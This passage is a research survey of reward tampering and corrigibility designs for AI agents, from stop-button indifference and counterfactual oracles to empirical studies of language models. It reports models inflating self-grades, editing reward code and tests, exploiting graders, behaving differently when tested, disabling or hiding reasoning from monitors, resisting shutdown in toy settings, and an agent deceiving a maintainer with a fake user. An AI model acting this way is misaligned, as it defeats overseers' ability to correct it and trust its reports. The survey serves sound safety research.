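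The robot averages about 0.50 points per visitor if it judges on appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband.

One remedy is to score each drink by whether the visitor *would have had* a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. That depends only on the visitor's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The drawback is that real wristbands no longer affect the robot's reward, so a manager can't change the reward for serving a visitor by taking their wristband away.

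Another remedy is to count only the visitors whose ID a person checks. More generally, let $Z$ be an event that the agent can't influence, and let the agent receive a fixed reward $c$ whenever $Z$ happens and its usual reward $R$ otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$P(Z)\,c + \big(1-P(Z)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{not } Z]$$

The agent's choices affect only the last factor, so it acts as if $Z$ were impossible. At the concert, $Z$ is the event that nobody checks the ID. The robot therefore behaves as if someone will always check it, although only one visitor in a hundred is checked.

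Designers could treat a stop button the same way. Suppose the button works through a relay that fails at random one time in a million, and the agent earns reward only if the relay fails. The agent then acts as if pressing the button had no effect, so it has no reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

But such an agent plans for a one-in-a-million event as if it were certain. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to someone who will bet on tails at any odds. The agent might start a dangerous machine because it expects to be there to switch the machine off. The agent must also be unable to influence the relay, since otherwise it could raise its expected reward by making the relay fail more often.

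A third method compensates the agent for a change of goal, an idea that Holtman later used in the simulated car factory. When people replace the reward function $R$ with $R'$, the agent receives a one-off compensation of

$$C = V^*_R - V_{R'}$$

which is what it could have earned under the old function minus what it now expects under the new one. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent with the wrong function expected 200 points from keeping rocks. After the correction it expects 100 from keeping one diamond, so the compensation is 100 and its total is 200 either way. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that an agent with this compensation acts optimally for the old function until the change and for the new one afterwards.

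An indifferent agent doesn't resist correction, but has no reason to protect the means of correction either. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the compensation term. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on agents that learn a person's goals by interacting with that person, identifies two further gaps in a simple version of the scheme. This version compensates the agent only for what it could still earn once it has reached the button. Such an agent may prefer a route that avoids the button, and it may build other agents that have no button.

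### The counterfactual oracle

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. Its answers still affect the world, because people read them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release it.

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally a machine erases the answer before anyone sees it, and an automatic system waits for the true outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote.

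Suppose the question is what profit $F$ a company will make, the oracle answers $o$, and the chance of erasure is 1 per cent. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

$$0.01 \times \mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2 \mid \text{erased}\big] \;+\; 0.99 \times 0$$

The second term covers the case where people read the answer, and it is zero whatever they do. In the first term nobody has read the answer, so $F$ doesn't depend on $o$. The oracle's best answer is therefore the profit it expects if nobody reads its forecast. A lower chance of erasure would shrink every answer's expected reward by the same factor, without changing the best answer.

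Suppose the company would make 6 million if no forecast were published, but investors react to a published forecast $o$ and change the profit to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6\,o$. An oracle scored on published forecasts could answer 10.5, because $4.2 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. This forecast would be exactly right, but only because it was published. The counterfactual oracle answers 6. If it answered 10.5, its expected reward would fall from 0 to $-0.01 \times 4.5^2$, or about −0.2. It also wouldn't benefit from an answer designed to persuade people to release it, since it would get no reward when people read the answer and would be scored on a bad forecast when nobody did.

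Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to make such forecasts for 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when its answers were erased but not when they were published, because publishing a forecast can change the profit. A published forecast of 6, for example, leads to a profit of 7.8.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

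The design has practical limits. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The automatic system must be able to measure the outcome, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even after an erasure. People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. Finally, the automatic system still receives the erased answers, so if an answer could corrupt that system, the oracle would have an incentive to write it.

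### Learning a goal without steering it

Many agents have to learn their goal while they pursue it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment and $h$ the agent's history so far. The probability that the right reward function is $R$ must then have the form

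$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent can find out which environment it is in, but it can't change which reward function belongs to that environment.

A weaker condition is that no policy changes the agent's expected final reward function, averaged over the possibilities. Armstrong and colleagues call a process that meets this condition *unriggable*. They illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1.

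- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them only reveals what both think.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, and the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

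An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it wants the other side to win, but it can't change which side it will play. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half either way. The agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

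If its learning process is riggable, an agent may even choose an action that is certain to be worse under every goal it might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever the career.

| Action | Reward if the goal is banking | Reward if the goal is medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is 1 point better in both columns. But the choice of parent also determines the goal, so the child asks the mother, for 9 points rather than 1.

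Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process can produce this behaviour if the reward functions have suitable values. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, $a$ and $b$, lead to different expected reward functions. Suppose we keep the learning rule but replace the reward functions, so that the one $a$ leads to gives 1 point for $a$ and 2 for $b$, and the one $b$ leads to gives −1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Both functions favour $b$ by a point, but the agent takes $a$ because it scores each action with the function that action leads to, which gives 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

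This can't happen under an unriggable process, where no action shifts the expected reward function. A policy that is guaranteed to earn more under every candidate function then also earns more under their average, so the agent prefers it.

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by fixing a default policy and using the reward function that the agent *would have learned* by following it. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

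| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | True reward with the counterfactual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother before taking the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, and the parents may disagree | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
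| Only that the parents agree | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent's goal stays an even mixture of the two careers until it asks. The money is worth 5 points under that mixture, so the agent avoids hearing an answer it can already predict.

The counterfactual goal prevents the agent from steering what it learns, but it also limits what people can change later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

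An uninfluenceable goal can also be wrong. The mother may give bad advice, and a reward function that someone picked at random yesterday is as uninfluenceable as one that a committee spent years writing.

### Counterfactual planning

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the counterfactual into the world model the agent plans with. The agent first learns a model of its environment that is as accurate as possible. It then makes a deliberately altered copy of that model, called the *planning world*, finds the best action there, and takes the same action in the real world.

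In the planning world, the stop button does nothing. Even if the agent predicts that someone will press the button, it expects to keep working, so it has no direct reason to guard it. In the real world, pressing the button stops the agent through a mechanism that the plan leaves out.

Holtman treats a terminal for updating the reward function in a similar way. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips in a step, or use the step to type in a new reward function that gives it $10^{10000}$ points. An agent that plans with an accurate model types in the new function. It would fight its operators for the terminal even if it had a 1 per cent chance of winning. In Holtman's planning world, the present reward function stays in force whatever anyone types, so the agent makes paperclips. It behaves much like the agent in the diamond grid that ignores future changes to its reward function.

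The planning world also supplies a measure of how powerful the agent has become, namely the expected utility $U$ of its best plan. Holtman adds an *interlock*, a safety device that stops the agent if

$$U > U_{\max}$$

The agent could earn 500 points by doing its job and 1,000 by taking over the building. If $U_{\max}$ is 800, the interlock stops the agent when it finds the takeover plan, before the agent takes the first step. The planning world contains no interlock, so the agent has no direct reason to disable it or to keep $U$ just below 800. But the interlock is triggered only by a plan's value, so it would allow a harmful plan worth 700 and stop an agent that had found a harmless way to double its output.

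Holtman describes several ways in which these mechanisms could fail:

- The agent may have an indirect reason to control the button. If it plans to threaten people into making paperclips, its model may predict that the threats will work better once nobody can reach the button.
- The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to its metal, which it could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby.
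- The agent could falsify the readings of the sensor that counts paperclips. Holtman proposes capping the reward and surrounding the sensor and the agent's computer with alarms. If the penalty for setting one off is 200 times the most that tampering could earn, even a 1 per cent chance of detection makes tampering unprofitable.
- The agent might build a helper without an interlock. The helper's contribution raises $U$, so the interlock may stop the agent before it finishes building. But if the helper is already running, the interlock won't stop it. Holtman calls the general problem unsolved.

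Holtman also designed an oracle that plans for a world in which its screen stays blank. This removes the incentive to manipulate readers without anyone having to erase real answers, but the learning system has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, which it may never have observed. Such an oracle is most useful for warnings, because people who ask about a future danger want to know what will happen if nobody warns them, so that they can prevent it.

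### Leaving a path out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise several of these designs. Designers first decide which part of the world is *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent's score then counts every effect of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. For an action $a$, the score is

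$$U\big(a,\; Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate part would have been in if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get past only by pushing the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in for the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as the delicate part and compute the score as if the person had stayed on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

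Unlike an impact penalty, this score gives the agent no incentive to keep the person where they are. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, which is now clear, and has no reason to pull them out. A penalty for *having* a person in the river would have no effect either, because the score ignores the person's position.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it.

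They tested the method on simulated systems that recommend articles, in which users become more interested in the topics they see. An ordinary system gradually encourages predictable users to visit more often and to develop even more predictable tastes. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. This removed the incentive to manipulate users, but their preferences still changed because even random recommendations altered what they liked.

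The method also depends on a correct account of cause and effect. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine how much of an effect travels along a particular causal path. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to choose the right variables for the delicate part. If they include a user's opinions but leave out the user's mood, a recommender can still earn more reward by making people angry.

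### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that lets people correct the agent or shut it down. The method first gives the agent a free choice to accept or reject any update that arrives through a channel its designers have approved. It then scores each action by how well the *original* goal would do if the agent rejected updates, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ if the agent actually accepts them:

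$$R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a \text{ with updates rejected}) + \delta \cdot [\text{updates accepted}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it doesn't. The agent gets this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and it optimises only for the next reward.

Suppose the robot with the box has a direct route worth 8.1 points, but there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will ask it to shut down on the way. A detour worth 6.56 points passes a button that blocks such requests. Let $\delta$ be 1.

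| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject shutdown | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 4.05 | 9.10 |
| Press the button, reject shutdown | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 6.56 | 7.56 |

Under the original goal, the robot takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If designers took away its ability to refuse, it would press the button first. After the transformation, it takes the direct route and accepts the request. Pressing the button adds nothing to its score, because the score is calculated as if requests won't stop it.

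Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible as long as the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. Hudson also proved that, until someone requests an update, the agent does as well by the original goal as it did before the transformation. This second result requires the world to respond to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal the agent has. That condition fails if people treat a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more. Because the reward arrives before the action takes effect, the agent can't increase that reward by using the action to tamper with its goal.

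The transformation discourages the agent from blocking updates only if blocking them lowers its score, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that it always does. The agent may also break an update channel by accident, or do serious damage before anyone sends a correction. Because the agent is scored as if it will finish what it starts, it has no reason to make its work safe to interrupt unless the original goal gives it one. An extension discourages the agent from building helpers that resist correction, but it needs a list of the actions that would create them.

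In one experiment, an agent had to cross a tile that ordered a shutdown 90 per cent of the time. After 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of tests, and standard agents in 6 per cent. When no approved shutdown request could arrive, the transformed agents always reached their target. A third group, which could not refuse shutdown, disabled the approved channel in 62.5 per cent of tests. In a second experiment, picking certain fruit triggered an update. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid this fruit, while the transformed agents picked it and accepted nearly every update.

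Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the goal in their instructions. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would stop them if it detected an intention to cheat.

| Instructions | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests without getting caught | not possible | 16.2% | 91.7% |
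| The same, with the option to disable the monitor | 73.4% | 17.3% | 87.0% |
| Transformed goal, with the same option | 1.0% | 0.1% | 92.2% |

The fall from 73.4 to 1.0 per cent is weak evidence for the transformation, because the instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. The drop in disguised reasoning is more informative, because the instructions about the goal did not mention disguise. However, most of the disguised reasoning came from one model. The transformation made no difference to the cheating, which the original goal required. The transformation can make an agent accept a correction, but people still have to notice that the goal is wrong and send one.

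## Reward tampering in language models and the defences tested there

In theory, an agent tampers with its reward when it can and calculates that doing so would increase its reward. Language models learn their behaviour through training and may never make that calculation, so researchers have given them opportunities to tamper and recorded what they did.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The researchers compared three conditions:

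- *Control*: a program scores each answer, and the score is the reward.
- *Honest*: the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the program's score is still the reward.
- *Self-grade*: the model's own grade is the reward.

The honest and self-grade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from making the grade the reward.

A short proof shows why we should expect an agent to tamper from the start. Suppose tampering always earns 1 per step and honest work earns at most $r$. An agent that works honestly for one step and then always tampers gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, while one that tampers from the start gets $1/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1-r$, so if honest work earns at most 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 by delaying one step. The proof assumes that tampering is always possible and never punished. This is true of self-grading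 but not of an agent that people might switch off.

When the Llama model graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it wasn't.

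Using the grade as the reward therefore added about 0.37 to the inflation for summaries. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the scoring program, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives low scores to good summaries that are worded differently. Models that inflated their grades didn't always stop doing the task, since Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while overrating its answers.

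This is wireheading, but it requires no planning. Whenever the model happens to write a high grade, it gets a high reward, so training makes high grades more common. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. A model might also inflate grades that didn't count as reward if it had learned that they could influence whether people deployed it.

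### From flattery to editing the reward code

The earlier paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of gaming would go on to worse ones. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

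The model rewrote the reward code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In seven of these, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. After the researchers trained the first model not to flatter users, it still tampered, but less often.

The model rarely edited its reward code, and its training tasks were much easier to game than ordinary ones. Still, nobody had rewarded it for making such edits beforehand.

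### What the figures from 2026 count

A model that writes a program to recognise the test cases and return stored answers is reward hacking, but the test still runs as its designers intended. It is wireheading if the model rewrites the test itself. Many of the figures from 2026 combine both kinds of cheating.

In November 2026, the LessWrong contributor peralice reported results from a benchmark of tasks designed to elicit cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, mostly on two of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30 per cent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that similarly found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

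Some of this improvement may come from models recognising tests. On one task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. These were quick experiments, and peralice called the results very tentative.

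Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness in its models' internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, this activity suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema (2026), who discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

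Other published results come closer to tampering. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reported that in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded and 6 per cent showed active attempts to exploit the grader. These attempts were not necessarily tampering, because a model can exploit a grader without altering it.

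*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes two cases that show the difference. In one, the model had to make code run faster, and it moved the work outside the part that the grader timed. The timer was intact but no longer measured the whole job. In the other, the model cheated by training a forecasting system on the data that the grader would use to test it, but the grader itself worked as intended.

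None of these figures measures how often current models alter their tests or graders. Denison's one in 730 is the rate for a 2024 model after training designed to encourage gaming.

### Whether reward is the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we should not expect trained agents to wirehead by default. In most training, reward determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces the computations that led to an action, and the model never receives it as something it can want. A robot rewarded for delivering boxes may therefore come to care about delivering boxes, or may simply form a habit of doing so.

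The household robot shows how this differs from planning. If it plans for return, it opens the panel and sets its reward register, for 90 instead of 8.1. Now suppose a robot learns by trial and error, and currently opens the panel with probability $p$. Under the simplest training method of this kind, the average push towards opening the panel is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(90 - 8.1)$$

The push is about 20 if $p$ is one half and 0.00008 if $p$ is one in a million. If the robot never opens the panel, the push is zero, because training can't reinforce an action that the robot never takes.

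Turner added that by the time an agent is capable enough to consider tampering, it may already care about something other than reward. It could then avoid tampering because it foresees that tampering would change what it cares about. Such an agent would behave as if it had been designed to judge plans by its present utility function.

The experiment by Denison and colleagues shows a weakness in the first part of this argument. The model didn't need to discover tampering by chance, because easier forms of gaming had already made tampering more likely. With $p$ at one in 730, the push in the formula is about 0.11, roughly 1,400 times the push at one in a million. A model whose training data describes how developers train AI might also come up with tampering on its own.

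Some models reason about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this affects the models' behaviour. When a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks its grader's approval acts the same as one that follows people's intentions. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and a leadership that preferred honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences.

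Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor to be honest. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from training, both from before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
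|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so further training made the model much more responsive to what it expected the grader to reward. In tests aimed at this behaviour, the o3 versions explicitly reasoned about graders in about 30 per cent of transcripts. In one example selected by the researchers, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader.

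This is good evidence that trained models take account of how people score them, but it doesn't show that they want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, whatever its reason. A model that pleases the grader only to prevent developers from changing some other goal would still count.

The effect may also depend on how developers train a model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more common.

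### Christiano's warning

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026), in *Sock puppets*, summarised part of the concern: training rewards models for getting high scores, not for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading.

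Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. The agent had published malicious code to complete its assignment, and a maintainer of the software was blocking it. It hid what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the maintainer that its request was reasonable. This resembles tampering with feedback, because the agent manipulated someone who was judging its work. But it did so to finish a task, not to raise a reward, so the case is stronger evidence of deception than of wireheading.

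Christiano has said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a low rate of cheating in tests may not mean a low rate elsewhere.

### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

Some tampering takes preparation. A robot that covers its camera, for example, gains no reward from doing so until later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the preparation because it credits each step with all the reward that follows.

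*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise only

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is an overseer's approval of the step. The overseer considers where the step is likely to lead, but must give its approval without waiting to see the result. If it waited, the agent could again earn credit for a plan that the overseer had misunderstood.

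When the robot opens its panel, ordinary training credits that step with 90, while MONA credits it with the immediate reward of 0 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives 0 for opening the panel and 8 for a step towards the table, the robot learns to walk to the table. But if a single action altered the register and immediately earned 10 points, MONA would reinforce it unless the overseer disapproved strongly enough.

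Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the model's programs were correct more often.
- A language model assessed loan applications in two steps. With ordinary training, it learned to pass itself coded information about a personal characteristic that it was not supposed to use. MONA prevented this.
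- In a small grid, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box so that it could push in more boxes and collect extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The third setting is the clearest case of wireheading, but its agent was not a language model. The first setting is close to wireheading because the tests were part of the process that computed the model's reward.

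MONA improves safety but limits the agent, which can't discover a good long-term plan unless the overseer recognises the value of each step. It also depends on the overseer disapproving of steps that prepare for tampering, which becomes harder as models learn to plan in ways that people don't understand.

MONA applies a point from Cohen's argument about guarding reward, that a short-sighted agent has much less to gain from an elaborate takeover than a far-sighted one. Hudson's corrigibility transformation also has the agent optimise only its next reward, but it scores the agent's actions by a different rule.

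### Cutting the link, or removing what cheating taught

The simplest defence is to ignore the model's self-assigned grade, as Africa and Ting did in their honest condition. In Everitt and Hutter's causal diagrams, this deletes the path from the grade to the reward. It works when developers have another source of reward, such as a program that checks whether the answer is correct. It is less useful for tasks that only the model can judge, which are the tasks where self-grading is most attractive.

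Developers can also use a monitor, a second program that detects cheating, and subtract a penalty from the reward. But training then rewards any cheating the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) proposed GRAFT, which instead gives the model a removable set of parameters. When the monitor detects cheating, training may change only those parameters, and the developers remove them afterwards.

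If a monitor catches half of a model's hacks, penalising those hacks makes them less common, but the other half still earn reward. GRAFT instead lets the model learn the caught hacks in the removable parameters, in the hope that it will store related behaviour there too. In the experiments, removing the parameters could also stop hacks that the monitor had been unable to detect, and the models still learned their tasks. However, the experiments used small models and simple monitors.

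GRAFT has no counterpart among the theoretical designs, which specify how an agent should score its plans. It fits better with co-author Turner's view that reward shapes a model.

Better training tasks remove some opportunities to cheat. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects such repairs and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

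### Which designs remain untested

Few of the theoretical designs have reached language models in their original form. The table gives the closest test of each.

| Design | Closest test on a language model |
|---|---|
| No path from the agent's own grade to its reward | Africa and Ting's honest condition |
| Short-sighted optimisation | MONA |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | Divergence penalties, including those tested by Laidlaw and colleagues |
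| Attainable utility preservation | Calibrated Collective Oversight, which uses overseers' scores instead of Q-values |
| Corrigibility transformation | Hudson's test, which put the goal in the instructions instead of training it |
| Relative reachability | None |
| Pessimism over world models | None |
| The consistency condition of value reinforcement learning | None |
| Counterfactual oracles and uninfluenceable learning | None |

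Calibrated Collective Oversight addressed harmful actions, not tampering, so no version of attainable utility preservation has been shown to stop a language model from wireheading. The formulas give little reason to expect it would, since a quiet edit to a memory cell has almost no measured impact.

Most of the untested designs need quantities that nobody can yet compute for a language model, such as the reachability of every state or the probability of every world model.

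The counterfactual oracle is an exception, since a developer could hide a random 1 per cent of a model's forecasts from all readers and train the model only on those. Training on questions about past events already has part of this effect, because new forecasts can't change those events.
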